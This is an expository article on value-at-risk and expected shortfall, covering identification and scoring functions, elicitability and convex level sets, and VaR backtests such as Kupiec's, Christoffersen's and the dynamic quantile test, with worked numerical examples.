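# Identification functions for value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk, and the calibration tests built on them

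## Value-at-risk, conditional value-at-risk and what it means to test a forecast

Value-at-risk (VaR) and expected shortfall (ES) measure the risk of large losses for a bank, insurer or investor. VaR is a threshold that the loss should exceed only rarely, say on one day in a hundred. ES is the average loss over the worst days. Regulators use such measures to set the capital that financial firms must hold. Banking rules have moved from VaR to ES, while Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers, still uses VaR (Laudagé and Sass, 2025, *PELVE from a regulatory perspective*).

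A firm has to state its VaR or ES before the loss occurs, so each figure is a forecast that someone has to check afterwards. Many of these checks use identification functions, which combine a forecast with an outcome and average to zero when the forecast is right.

### The loss distribution, VaR and ES

Let Y be tomorrow's loss, still unknown, and y the loss that then occurs. Positive values are losses and negative values are gains. The loss distribution assigns to every number x the probability F(x) that Y is at most x. VaR at level α is the α-quantile of this distribution:

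VaR_α(Y) = the smallest x with F(x) ≥ α.

The level α is close to one, typically 0.975 or 0.99. If F has no jumps, the loss exceeds VaR with probability 1 − α. ES at level α is the average of the VaR values at all levels from α up to 1:

ES_α(Y) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u(Y) du, with u running from α to 1.

For a distribution without jumps, ES equals the mean loss given that the loss exceeds VaR. The letters v and e stand for forecasts of VaR and ES.

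*Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) gives formulas for VaR and ES when the loss is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. VaR is μ + zσ, where z is the α-quantile of the standard normal distribution. ES is μ + σφ(z)/(1 − α), where φ is the standard normal density. At α = 0.975, with μ = 0 and σ = 1, VaR is 1.960 and ES is 0.05845/0.025 = 2.338.

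VaR does not measure the size of the losses beyond it. A trader can make the largest possible loss much larger without changing VaR. Sarykalin and colleagues give the example of selling unhedged options, which carries a very small chance of an enormous loss. VaR can also penalise diversification, a defect that Acerbi and Tasche (2002) discuss in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*. For example, suppose two independent loans each lose 100 with probability 2% and otherwise lose nothing. At level 0.975, each loan has a VaR of zero because the chance of no loss is 98%. For the two together, that chance drops to 96.04%, so their joint VaR is 100. ES does not have this defect. It is 80 for each loan and 101.6 for the pair, less than the sum of 160.

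### Why 97.5% for one and 99% for the other

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, chose ES over VaR because VaR fails to capture tail risk. Its October 2013 consultation paper, *Fundamental review of the trading book*, combined this change with a lower level, 97.5% instead of 99%. The Committee expected ES at 97.5% to capture about as much risk as VaR at 99%, with model output that was generally more stable and often less sensitive to extreme outliers. The current rules, published by the Bank for International Settlements, keep that level and require banks with internal models to compute ES daily.

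For a standard normal loss the two figures almost coincide: ES at 97.5% is 2.338 and VaR at 99% is 2.326. Heavier tails break the match. Assa, Lin and Wang (2022), in *Calibrating distribution models from PELVE*, study the factor by which the 1% tail probability must grow for ES to equal the old VaR. The factor is about 2.5 for a normal loss, which makes the Basel swap neutral. It is about 2.72 for an exponential loss, and higher still for the generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of heavy tails, when its shape parameter ξ is positive. Applied to three distributions, the definitions give these values:

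| Loss distribution | VaR at 97.5% | ES at 97.5% | VaR at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 1.960 | 2.338 | 2.326 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 3.689 | 4.689 | 4.605 |
| Generalised Pareto, ξ = 0.25 | 6.06 | 9.41 | 8.65 |

In the last row, the new measure, ES at 97.5%, is about 9% larger than the old one. Assa and colleagues report that it is often larger for real financial assets too.

The Committee's point about stability can be consistent with Sarykalin and colleagues' finding that VaR estimates are statistically more stable than ES estimates, because the Committee was comparing different levels. In a year of 250 trading days, about six losses lie beyond the 97.5% VaR and only two or three beyond the 99% VaR, so an estimate at the lower level is based on more data.

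### Conditional value-at-risk, CoVaR and conditional forecasts

*Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) usually means expected shortfall (ES). Despite its name, it is a mean over a tail, not a quantile. The name comes from Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), which also lists the names "mean excess loss", "mean shortfall" and "tail VaR". Acerbi and Tasche showed that ES and CVaR are the same under the general definition of CVaR, which also covers distributions with jumps.

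Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, instead define CVaR as the mean of the losses that exceed VaR, which they note equals ES for continuous losses. The Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for market risk*, the standard for market-risk capital, defines ES similarly, as an average of all potential losses exceeding VaR.

The definitions part ways when a single loss value has positive probability, so that F jumps there. Acerbi and Tasche point to books of untraded loans and to portfolios with derivatives. Sarykalin and colleagues work through a case with six equally likely losses. Let these be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and set α = 7/12. VaR is then 4. The worst 5/12 of the probability contains all of the 6, all of the 5 and half of the 4, so the 4 has to be split:

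ES = 1/5 × 4 + 2/5 × 5 + 2/5 × 6 = 5.2.

The losses strictly above VaR average 5.5, and those at or above VaR average 5. When α moves just past 2/3, VaR jumps to 5 and the mean of the losses strictly above it jumps from 5.5 to 6, whereas ES rises continuously through 5.5. Acerbi and Tasche count this continuity among the advantages of ES, since a small change in α cannot cause a large change in the measured risk.

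The double usage has also misled specialists. Some authors held that CVaR is a coherent risk measure, meaning that it satisfies a set of axioms including the one about diversification, and others disagreed. *Conditional Expectation as Quantile Derivative* attributes the disagreement to different definitions of CVaR. From here on, CVaR means ES, with the split where one is needed.

Unlike CVaR, *CoVaR* is a conditional quantile, the VaR of one loss given that another loss has reached or passed its own VaR. It measures, for instance, how badly one bank may fare when the whole market is in distress. The two terms are easy to confuse, since Fissler and Hoga (2022), in *Backtesting Systemic Risk Forecasts using Multi-Objective Elicitability*, spell out CoVaR as "conditional value-at-risk" too.

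A *conditional VaR forecast* may just be a VaR forecast that uses past information. Suppose that losses are normal with mean zero, with standard deviation 1 on calm days and 3 on turbulent days, and that everyone knows the evening before which kind of day is coming. The conditional forecasts of VaR at level 0.975 are then 1.96 for a calm day and 5.88 for a turbulent one. If half of all days are turbulent, a forecaster who ignores the difference and publishes the same number every day should publish about 4.93, the 0.975 quantile of the mixed distribution.

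Sign conventions and levels, like names, vary between authors. Laudagé and Sass treat positive values as gains and work with levels near zero, as do Acerbi and Tasche. Assa and colleagues count losses as positive but also use small levels, so their VaR at 1% is the Basel Committee's VaR at 99%. Converting to losses and levels near one means replacing a small level λ by α = 1 − λ and, where gains are positive, reversing the sign of the outcome. Mixing the conventions can cause large errors. Sarykalin and colleagues otherwise use losses and levels near one, but their integral for ES averages over levels from 0 to α. With α = 0.975, that formula gives about −0.06 for a standard normal loss, while the correct value is 2.338.

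### One forecast, one loss, and a distribution nobody sees

On the evening of day t − 1, a forecaster uses the available information, such as past losses and current positions, to issue forecasts v_t and e_t for the next day. Their targets are the VaR and ES of the distribution of day t's loss given that information. Nolde and Ziegel (2017), in *Elicitability and backtesting*, call these targets the optimal conditional forecast. Day t then produces a single loss, y_t.

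We never observe the loss distribution itself, only one loss from it. By the next evening markets and positions have changed, and so has the distribution, so we cannot tell whether a single forecast was right. Suppose the VaR forecast at level 0.975 was 1.96 and the loss was 3. The forecast may still have been correct, because losses exceed a correct forecast on one day in forty. A loss of 0.5 would have been just as consistent with a forecast of 1 or 10. ES is even harder to judge from one day, because it is an average that no single loss has to equal, and on 39 days out of 40 the loss does not reach the tail.

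Many days are more informative than one. If the forecasts are right, losses should exceed the VaR forecasts on about a fraction 1 − α of days, even though the loss distribution differs from day to day. An identification function extends this idea. Its expectation is zero on every day with a correct forecast, so its average over a long record should be close to zero. How close depends on the number of days and, for ES, mainly on the few days in the tail.

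A *backtest* checks past forecasts against the outcomes that followed. Fissler and Hoga distinguish between judging a series of forecasts on its own, which statisticians call assessing its calibration, and comparing rival forecasting methods. The Basel Committee bases capital requirements on ES but defines backtesting as a comparison of daily profits and losses with VaR.

### What a test can establish

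Even correct forecasts rarely produce an average of exactly zero, so a tester needs a rule for deciding when the gap is too large to be chance. The *null hypothesis* is the claim the tester tries to refute with the data. In Nolde and Ziegel's account of traditional backtests, it is that the risk measurement procedure is correct. The *size* of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is true. *Power* is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false, and it depends on how the forecasts are wrong. The *p-value* is the probability, assuming the null hypothesis is true, of data at least as unfavourable to it as those observed. A tester usually rejects when the p-value falls below a limit fixed in advance, often 5%. This limit is unrelated to α, the level of the risk measure.

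The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows the trade-off between size and power for a test that counts hits, the days on which the loss exceeds the VaR forecast, among 250 independent days at level 0.99. If a supervisor rejects a model after five or more hits, an accurate model fails with probability 10.8%, which is the size. A model whose forecasts cover only 98% of losses, and which therefore has twice as many hits on average as an accurate one, passes with probability 43.9%, so the power against this error is 56.1%. Raising the cut-off to seven hits reduces the size to 1.4%, but the inaccurate model then passes with probability 76.4%. The Committee found no single cut-off that keeps both kinds of mistake rare.

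A bank that "passes" a backtest has therefore not shown that its forecasts are right, so Nolde and Ziegel call the terminology somewhat misleading. To show that the forecasts are right, with a known, small risk of error, a tester would need to control the test's power against every way they could be wrong, and there are far too many of those.

The forecaster's constant VaR of 4.93 is far too high on calm days, when hits almost never occur, and too low on turbulent days, when they occur 5% of the time. Over all days the rate is the required 2.5%. If each day is calm or turbulent at random, independently of the other days, the total number of hits has exactly the distribution that correct forecasts would produce, so a test that only counts hits will reject this forecaster no more often than a perfect one, however many years of data it uses.

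## What makes an identification function or a scoring function strict

In the example of calm and turbulent days, the constant forecast of 4.93 passes a hit count, but a constant forecast of 4 would fail in the long run, since losses would exceed it on about 4.6% of days instead of 2.5%. If F has no jumps or flat stretches, only the true quantile gives the required hit rate. A condition that holds only at the true value is called strict, and the rest of the theory depends on this property.

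### Definitions relative to a class of distributions

A functional T assigns a value T(F) to every distribution F in some class, such as all distributions with a finite mean. Let r be a forecast of that value and let Y be a loss with distribution F. Dimitriadis, Fissler and Ziegel (2022), in *Osband's Principle for Identification Functions*, call V(r, y) an *identification function* for T on the class if, for every F in the class, the expectation of V(r, Y) is zero when r = T(F). The function is *strict* if the expectation is zero in no other case:

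E[V(r, Y)] = 0 if and only if r = T(F).

A functional is *identifiable* on a class if it has a strict identification function there.

The definitions for scores run in parallel. A scoring function S(r, y) is the penalty for forecasting r when y occurs. Gneiting (2010), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, calls it *consistent* for T on the class if no forecast has a smaller expected penalty than the true value:

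E[S(T(F), Y)] ≤ E[S(r, Y)] for every forecast r and every F in the class.

A consistent scoring function is *strictly consistent* if r and T(F) have the same expected score under F only when r = T(F). A functional with a strictly consistent scoring function is *elicitable*, a term Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced in 2008.

### The mean

The simplest strict identification function is the one for the mean, V(r, y) = r − y. Suppose a loan loses 100 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing, so the mean loss is 10. The expectation of V is then r − 10, which is 0 for a forecast of 10 and 2 for a forecast of 12.

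The usual score for the mean is squared error, S(r, y) = (r − y)². If the loss has mean μ and variance σ², the expected score is

E[(r − Y)²] = (r − μ)² + σ².

For the loan, σ² is 900, so the expected score is 900 at the correct forecast and 904 at a forecast of 12. Someone who sees only an average score of 904 cannot tell whether the forecast is slightly wrong or the losses are slightly more variable. The identification function has an expected value of zero at the correct forecast whatever the variance, so it suits tests of a single series of forecasts, while scores suit comparisons between forecasters.

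A score also has to match the functional. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored several forecasters. One knew the true mean for each day, and another predicted 0.05 every day, far below almost any plausible mean. The first had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the second had the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97. Expected absolute error is smallest at the median, which in this simulation was less than half the mean, so absolute error favoured forecasts that were too low.

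Whether a function is strict also depends on the class of distributions. Gneiting points out that squared error is strictly consistent for the mean when the class contains only distributions with a finite variance, but only consistent when it contains all distributions with a finite mean. For example, the generalised Pareto distribution with shape parameter ξ = 0.6 has a finite mean but an infinite variance, so the expected squared error is infinite for every forecast and all forecasts tie. Dropping the term y², which does not involve the forecast, restores strictness, because r² − 2ry has expectation r² − 2rμ, which is finite and smallest only at r = μ.

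On a narrow class of distributions, quite different functions can be strict for the same functional. Dimitriadis and colleagues give the example of symmetric distributions with a strictly increasing F, whose mean and median coincide. On this class, the mean is identified both by r − y and by the function that equals ½ when y ≤ r and −½ otherwise. The second function really identifies the median. For an exponential loss with mean 1, which is not symmetric, the expectation of the second function at the true mean is 0.132 instead of 0, so a correct forecast of the mean would fail a test based on it.

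### Zero at the truth is not enough

A function V(r, y) that is zero for every forecast r and outcome y is an identification function for every functional, because its expectation is zero at the true value of any functional, such as the mean or variance. But it is useless, because its average over any record is zero however bad the forecasts were. Similarly, a score that is always zero is consistent for every functional but not strictly consistent for any, unless the class of distributions or the set of permitted forecasts is trivial.

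Less obvious failures of strictness are more dangerous. Multiplying r − y by r gives a function with expectation r(r − μ), which is zero at the true mean but also at r = 0, so a forecaster who predicts zero every day passes. Dimitriadis and colleagues prove that, under mild regularity conditions, any strict identification function for a single-valued functional can be obtained from any other by multiplying it by a factor h(r) that is never zero. In this example h(r) = r, which violates that condition only at r = 0.

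Scores can fail in a similar way. For a fixed threshold K, one such score gives a penalty of |y − K| if the forecast and the outcome y lie on opposite sides of K, and zero otherwise. This score is consistent for the mean, but it distinguishes forecasts only by which side of K they are on. With K = 10 and a true mean of 12, forecasts of 11 and 500 have the same expected penalty as the correct forecast of 12.

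### From a score to an identification function and back

For a functional with a single numerical value, calculus connects the two kinds of function. Suppose S is strictly consistent and smooth in r. The expected score has its minimum at T(F), so if T(F) lies inside the range of possible forecasts, the slope there is zero. If the slope of the expectation equals the expectation of the slope, then

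E[S′(T(F), Y)] = 0,

where S′ is the derivative of S with respect to the forecast. S′ is therefore an identification function. For squared error, S′ = 2(r − y), which is twice the identification function for the mean.

This argument shows that the expected derivative is zero at the truth, but not that it is zero *only* there, because an expected score can also be flat away from its minimum. For example, the expectation of the score r⁴/4 − r³y/3 falls until r = μ and rises afterwards, so the score is strictly consistent for the mean. But its derivative, r²(r − y), has expectation r²(r − μ), which again has a false zero at r = 0.

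*Elicitation and Identification of Properties* (Steinwart, Pasin and colleagues, 2014) allows isolated exceptions like this one. Its definition of an identification function is otherwise the strict one, but it permits a set of exceptional forecasts with total length zero. The paper also constructs a worse case, a score whose derivative is zero whatever the outcome on at least half of the interval from 0 to 1, even though the expected score still rises with every move away from the truth.

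The opposite direction is safer. An identification function is *oriented* if its expectation is positive when the forecast is too high and negative when it is too low. The function r − y is oriented; y − r is not. Integrating r − y over the forecast, starting from zero, gives

∫ (s − y) ds = r²/2 − ry = ½(r − y)² − ½y², with s running from 0 to r.

This is half the squared error minus a term that the forecaster cannot influence. In general, the integrand has a positive expectation above the truth, so the expected score grows as the forecast moves up. Below the truth the expectation is negative, so the expected score grows as the forecast moves down. The expected score therefore has its only minimum at the truth, and of two forecasts on the same side of it, the nearer one has the better expected score. Starting with y − r would reverse the signs and make the truth the worst forecast.

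One can also multiply the oriented function by a positive weight w(s) before integrating. Each weight gives a different strictly consistent score, provided the expectations exist. For a positive quantity, w(s) = 1/s² leads to

S(r, y) = y/r − log(y/r) − 1,

which Gneiting lists under the name QLIKE. Its derivative is (r − y)/r². Squared error and QLIKE agree that the true mean is best, but they can rank wrong forecasts differently. If the mean is 10, a forecast of 5 beats a forecast of 20 in expected squared error, while under QLIKE the forecast of 20 wins.

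For the mean, this method yields essentially all consistent scores. Gneiting credits Savage (1971) with the result that, under regularity conditions, these scores have the form φ(y) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(y − r) for a convex function φ. Where φ has a second derivative, differentiating with respect to r gives φ″(r)(r − y), so φ″ is the weight. In general, the derivative of a consistent score is a factor h(r) times the identification function, a rule Gneiting calls *Osband's principle*.

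### Mixtures and convex level sets

Some functionals have no strict identification function at all, and a simple condition exposes many of them. Take two distributions F₀ and F₁ and toss a biased coin. With probability 1 − p the loss comes from F₀, and with probability p it comes from F₁. The resulting distribution is a *mixture*. The expectation of any function of the loss under the mixture is the weighted average of its expectations under F₀ and F₁:

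E_mix[V(r, Y)] = (1 − p) E₀[V(r, Y)] + p E₁[V(r, Y)].

Now suppose that F₀ and F₁ share the value r of the functional. If V is an identification function, both expectations on the right are zero, so the expectation under any mixture of F₀ and F₁ is zero too. If V is also strict, the functional must take the value r for every such mixture that belongs to the class.

A strictly consistent score leads to the same conclusion. The forecast r minimizes the expected penalty under both F₀ and F₁, so it also minimizes the weighted average of the two, which is the expected penalty under the mixture. By strictness, r is then the true value under the mixture. Both arguments use strictness only in the last step. An identification function that is always zero satisfies the first step for any functional, but it isn't strict, so it doesn't show that r is the true value under the mixture.

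A *level set* is the set of all distributions that share a value, and a set is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members. So the condition is that level sets must be convex. Osband found it in a 1985 doctoral thesis at Berkeley, *Providing Incentives for Better Cost Forecasting*, which Gneiting calls fundamental yet unpublished. Lambert, Pennock and Shoham proved a version for a finite set of outcomes. Gneiting then applied the idea to evaluating point forecasts and called the object in Osband's argument an "identification function". *Risk Functionals With Convex Level Sets* (Wang and Wei, 2018) and *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures* (Fissler, Liu and colleagues, 2024) both treat the condition as necessary for elicitability and for identifiability.

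### When the condition is also sufficient

Gneiting left open whether convex level sets are enough. Steinwart and colleagues showed that they are for functionals with a single numerical value, under conditions on both the class of distributions and the functional. The class must consist of all distributions with a bounded density relative to some fixed finite measure that satisfies a mild separability requirement. Ordinary length on a bounded interval is one such measure, and it covers losses that stay within fixed limits. The functional must be continuous, so small changes in the probabilities change its value only a little. It must also be *strictly locally non-constant*, meaning that for any distribution whose value is not at the edge of the possible range, arbitrarily small changes to the density can raise or lower the value.

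Under these conditions, three statements are equivalent:

- every level set of the functional is convex;
- the functional is identifiable, with a bounded identification function;
- the functional is elicitable.

The hard part of the proof is getting from convex level sets to an identification function. For any possible value t, the theorem's conditions ensure that the distributions with a value below t form a convex set, as do those with a value above t. A flat boundary, the equivalent of a plane in ordinary space, can separate the two sets. Because expectations are linear in the distribution, this boundary corresponds to a function of the loss, V(t, y), whose expectation is positive for one set and negative for the other. The last step is to fit together the functions for different t so that they can be integrated into a score. Lambert had proposed much of this argument in a 2012 preprint,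 but Steinwart and colleagues found a serious error in the last step and had to take another route.

Without conditions such as continuity, convex level sets do not guarantee that a property is elicitable. The *mode*, the point where a density is highest, has convex level sets, since mixing two densities that both peak at r gives another that peaks at r. But it is not elicitable, as Frongillo and Waggoner explain in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation*, citing a 2014 proof by Heinrich. The mode is not continuous, because a tiny change to a density with two peaks of nearly equal height can move the mode from one peak to the other.

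However, a functional can violate the theorem's conditions and still have an identification function. If losses are unbounded, even the mean is not continuous in the theorem's sense. Moving a probability of 1/n to a loss of n changes the distribution less and less as n grows, but always raises the mean by about 1. The function r − y still identifies the mean, as direct calculation shows. The theorem also covers only functionals that return a single number. For those that return a vector, *Vector-Valued Property Elicitation* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) showed that convex level sets do not guarantee elicitability.

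### The variance fails, the mean and variance together succeed

Let one loss be 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another 10 or 12 with equal probability. Both have variance 1. Their even mixture takes the values 0, 2, 10 and 12 with probability ¼ each. Its mean is 6, and its variance is

(36 + 16 + 16 + 36)/4 = 26.

Both losses have variance 1, but their mixture has variance 26. An identification function for the variance would have expectation zero at 1 under both losses, and therefore also under the mixture, so it cannot be strict on a class that contains all three distributions. For the same reason, no scoring function for the variance is strictly consistent on such a class. Expected shortfall also fails the mixture condition.

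The extra 25 comes from the distance between the two means. In general, a mixture's variance is the weighted average of the two variances plus p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)². If all distributions in the class have the same known mean, the extra term disappears and the variance becomes identifiable. If that mean is zero, for instance, s − y² is a strict identification function for a variance forecast s.

When the mean is unknown, the forecaster can report it as well. Let m be the forecast of the mean and s the forecast of the variance. Dimitriadis and colleagues give this function with two components:

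V(m, s, y) = (m − y, s − (y − m)²).

The expectations of the components are m − μ and s − σ² − (m − μ)². The first is zero only if m = μ, and the second then reduces to s − σ², which is zero only if s = σ². Both components together are therefore strict for the pair on the class of distributions with a finite variance. The earlier counterexample no longer applies, because the two losses now have different values, (1, 1) and (11, 1), and their mixture need not have either value.

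The pair is also elicitable, because the mean of Y and the mean of Y² each have a strictly consistent score and together determine the variance. Frongillo and Waggoner say that the variance has an *elicitation complexity* of 2, meaning that the forecaster has to supply two elicitable numbers from which to compute it.

The second component alone does not identify the variance, because its expectation is zero at the wrong variance when the reported mean is wrong. For the mixture above, suppose the forecaster reports a mean of 1 instead of 6. The second component then has expectation zero at s = 51, although the true variance is 26. Only the first component, whose expectation is −5, shows the error.

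The size of the distortion depends on the choice of function. Dimitriadis and colleagues also consider a different second component, s + m² − y², which they get by adding 2m times the first component to the original second one. The new pair is just as strict, since both components have expectation zero only at (6, 26). But with the wrong mean of 1, the new second component has expectation zero at s = 61.

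## The zero-expectation condition that singles out a true quantile

The variance has no strict identification function of its own, but VaR does. It uses one fact about the day, whether the loss stayed within the forecast:

V(v, y) = 1{y ≤ v} − α.

Here 1{y ≤ v} equals 1 if the loss y is at most v, and 0 if it is larger. So V equals 1 − α on a day without a hit and −α on a day with one. At α = 0.99 these values are 0.01 and −0.99, and it takes 99 days without a hit to offset one hit. The expectation of 1{Y ≤ v} is the probability that Y is at most v, so

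E[V(v, Y)] = F(v) − α.

If F is continuous and strictly increasing, this expectation is zero at exactly one forecast, the true VaR. It is positive for higher forecasts and negative for lower ones, so V is oriented. Integrating V over the forecast, from y to v, gives (1{y ≤ v} − α)(v − y), a standard score for quantile forecasts known as the *check loss*.

Small errors in a high quantile can change the hit rate a lot. For a standard normal loss, VaR at 99% is 2.326. A forecast 10% too low produces hits on 1.81% of days instead of 1%, and a forecast 10% too high on 0.52%. The identification function equals −α for any loss beyond the forecast, whatever its size. This is a weakness, but it also means that the expectation exists for every loss distribution, even one with an infinite mean.

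### Flat stretches and jumps

Whether V is strict depends on the shape of F near the quantile, and Dimitriadis and colleagues distinguish three cases. For an exponential loss with mean 1, F(v) = 1 − e^(−v) is continuous and increasing. At α = 0.975, the expectation of V is 0.025 − e^(−v), which is zero only at the true VaR, 3.689.

If F is flat at the quantile, the expectation of V is zero for a whole interval of forecasts. Suppose a loss lies between 0 and 1 with probability 97.5% and between 10 and 11 otherwise, evenly spread within each range. F then stays at 0.975 from 1 to 10, and V has expectation zero for every forecast in that range. VaR is the smallest of these values, 1, but no test based on V can distinguish a forecast of 1 from a forecast of 10, since both lead to hits on the same days. V still identifies the quantile if the quantile is defined as the whole interval from 1 to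 10.

If F jumps over α, the expectation of V may have no zero. For the loan that loses 100 with probability 2% and otherwise nothing, again with α = 0.975, the expectation is −0.975 for forecasts below 0, 0.005 from 0 up to 100, and 0.025 from 100 on. The true VaR is 0, but forecasting it produces hits on 2% of days instead of 2.5%, so a test for a rate of exactly 2.5% will reject the correct forecast once the record is long enough. A test that rejects only for too many hits avoids this problem, because the probability of exceeding the true VaR is never more than 1 − α.

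From here on, loss distributions have neither a jump nor a flat stretch at the quantile.

### Correct forecasts make hits independent

The loss distribution changes from day to day. Let F_t be the distribution of day t's loss given everything known the evening before. The forecast v_t is part of that information, so it counts as a fixed number, and the same calculation gives

E[V(v_t, Y_t) | past] = F_t(v_t) − α.

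This is zero if and only if v_t is the α-quantile of F_t. A forecast that satisfies the condition every day is *conditionally calibrated*, and only the true conditional quantile does so. Nolde and Ziegel point out that Christoffersen had stated the same requirement in 1998 in terms of hits, namely that the probability of a hit tomorrow is 1 − α whatever has happened so far.

The hits of correct forecasts are therefore independent. The probability of hits on both day 1 and day 2 is the probability of a hit on day 1 times the probability of a hit on day 2 given a hit on day 1. Both factors are 1 − α, because a correct forecast has that probability of a hit whatever happened on earlier days, so the product is (1 − α)². Repeating the argument day by day gives the probability of any sequence of hits and non-hits. The number of hits in n days then has a binomial distribution with parameters n and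 1 − α.

The argument doesn't restrict the losses, which can have heavy tails, volatility that rises and falls for months at a time, and large values that follow one another. As long as the forecasts keep up with these changes, the hits behave like tosses of a biased coin. Nolde and Ziegel find it remarkable that this result needs essentially no assumptions. It lets a tester of VaR calculate exact p-values even for a short record. Forecasts of the mean have no equivalent result, because the spread of the errors r − y depends on the unknown loss distribution.

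The argument holds only for forecasts that look one period ahead. If a bank forecasts its ten-day loss every day, one crash can cause hits on up to ten overlapping forecasts. The tester then has to rely on approximations for long records.

### From the right average to the right forecast

The zero-expectation condition can be imposed with different degrees of strictness. The weakest version is calibration on average, which for VaR means that the overall hit rate is 1 − α. *Auto-calibration* is stricter and requires this rate at each forecast value, so that days with a forecast of 2 and days with a forecast of 6 both have it. Another version requires the rate within chosen groups of days, such as calm and turbulent ones. Conditional calibration requires it given all past information, and implies the other versions because conditional expectations that are all zero also average to zero.

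Calibration on average is easy to achieve without any skill. Suppose a forecaster of VaR at 99% draws a random number every evening. With probability 1% she announces a VaR of minus one billion, in effect promising a gain of a billion. Otherwise she announces a VaR of plus one billion. Her low forecasts always lead to a hit and her high ones never do, so her hit rate is the correct 1%. Because she picks the days at random, her hits are also independent, and their number has exactly the distribution that correct forecasts would give. But the forecasts are useless, as anyone can see by computing the hit rate separately for the low and high forecasts.

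A forecaster can also get the average right without random numbers. Engle and Manganelli (2004), in *CAViaR*, describe an adaptive rule that raises VaR after every hit and lowers it slightly on all other days. In its simplest form, with a step size b, the rule is

v_{t+1} = v_t − b V(v_t, y_t).

At α = 0.99 the forecast rises by 0.99b after a hit and otherwise falls by 0.01b. Summing these changes over n days gives an average V of (v_1 − v_{n+1})/(bn). So if the forecasts stay within fixed limits, the hit rate approaches 1% whatever the losses are, even though the rule contains no model of the market. Engle and Manganelli note that the rule uses little of the information in losses close to the VaR, and that it raises the forecast by the same amount after a narrow hit as after a huge one.

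The forecaster who always announces 4.93 for the 0.975 quantile, although half of all days are calm and half turbulent, makes a different mistake. Because his forecast never changes, calibration at each forecast value is the same condition as calibration on average, and he satisfies it. His forecast is miscalibrated only when calm and turbulent days are considered separately.

If he cannot know which kind of day is coming, however, 4.93 is the true quantile given what he knows. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) developed the theory of forecasts based on different sets of information, each of which can be calibrated relative to its own set. Suppose a colleague has a signal that correctly announces calm or turbulent days 80% of the time. Her correct forecasts are 5.59 after a turbulent signal and 3.47 after a calm one. She has hits on 2.5% of days after either signal, although she still has too many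 on days that turn out to be turbulent. Someone who knows the type of day in advance would forecast 5.88 for turbulent days and 1.96 for calm ones. All three forecasters' quantiles are calibrated relative to what each forecaster knows, so ranking them requires a scoring function.

The next table compares the four forecasters, assuming that one could have known the type of day the evening before and that the random forecaster sets her low VaR with probability 1 − α.

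| Forecaster | On average | At each forecast value | On calm and on turbulent days | Given all past information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the type of day | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Has a signal that is right 80% of the time | yes | yes | no | no |
| Announces the same VaR every day | yes | yes | no | no |
| Announces a tiny or enormous VaR at random | yes | no | yes | no |

Calibration at each forecast value and calibration within groups catch different errors, and neither implies the other. Dimitriadis and Puke (2026) warn in *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* that auto-calibration is easy to achieve when forecasts hardly change and much harder when they vary a lot over time. A test of auto-calibration alone may therefore favour forecasters who ignore information.

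### Three tests and the errors they can find

No tester can check the hit rate conditional on all past information, so each test checks whether a few quantities known in advance help predict V. Dimitriadis and Puke organize the common VaR backtests this way.

Kupiec's test (1995) uses no predictor at all. It compares the overall hit rate with 1 − α. For x hits in n days, its statistic is

LR = 2 [x ln((x/n)/(1 − α)) + (n − x) ln((1 − x/n)/α)],

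and for long records the tester rejects at the 5% level if LR is above 3.84. With 250 days at α = 0.99, six hits give 3.56 and seven give 5.50. No hits at all give 5.03, so the test rejects forecasts for being too high as well as too low. But 250 days are not a long record for such rare events. A correct forecaster has no hits with probability 8.1% and seven or more with probability 1.4%, so the test wrongly rejects in 9.5% of cases instead of 5%. The exact binomial distribution avoids this error.

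Christoffersen's test (1998) adds yesterday's hit as a predictor. It checks whether the hit rate is 1 − α both after a hit and after a day without one, so it can detect hits that come in clusters. Suppose each day has a 90% chance of being the same type, calm or turbulent, as the day before. The forecaster who always announces 4.93 has a hit rate of 4.5% after a hit and 2.4% after a day without one, because hits almost always occur on turbulent days. With enough data, the test will detect this difference. If calm and turbulent days occur in random order, a hit yesterday doesn't help predict one today, and the test cannot detect the error. The test is also limited by short records, because a year at the 99% level provides only two or three days from which to estimate the hit rate after a hit.

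Engle and Manganelli start from the criterion that the probability of exceeding VaR must be independent of all past information. Their *dynamic quantile test* regresses V on several predictors and rejects the forecasts if the coefficients, including the constant, are jointly too far from zero. Dimitriadis and Puke use the hits of the last four days as predictors, and add the current day's forecast in a variant they credit to Kuester and colleagues. The addition matters for the forecaster who picks her VaR at random. Her past hits do not help to predict her next one, so she passes all the other tests as often as a perfect forecaster would, but her current forecast predicts with certainty whether a hit will occur. A general Wald statistic covers these and any other choices of predictors.

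Dimitriadis and Puke applied these tests to 3,617 daily forecasts for S&P 500 futures, from 2008 to the end of 2021. One method, *historical simulation*, takes the quantile of the last 250 trading days as its forecast. Another, GARCH, updates its estimate of volatility after each day's return and here assumes normally distributed shocks. The last three columns give p-values:

| Level | Method | Hit rate | Kupiec | Christoffersen | Dynamic quantile |
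|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Historical simulation | 1.3% | 0.137 | 0.149 | 0.002 |
| 99% | GARCH | 1.8% | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| 95% | Historical simulation | 5.2% | 0.700 | 0.006 | 0.000 |
| 95% | GARCH | 5.4% | 0.266 | 0.543 | 0.066 |

At the 95% level, historical simulation has almost the right number of hits, but they come at the wrong times. It reacts slowly when markets turn, and Engle and Manganelli also point out that its VaR can drop sharply a year after a very bad day because that day leaves the window. At the 99% level, only the dynamic quantile test detects the bad timing. Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests reject GARCH and three more elaborate models but accept historical simulation, although it has by far the worst average check loss of the five.

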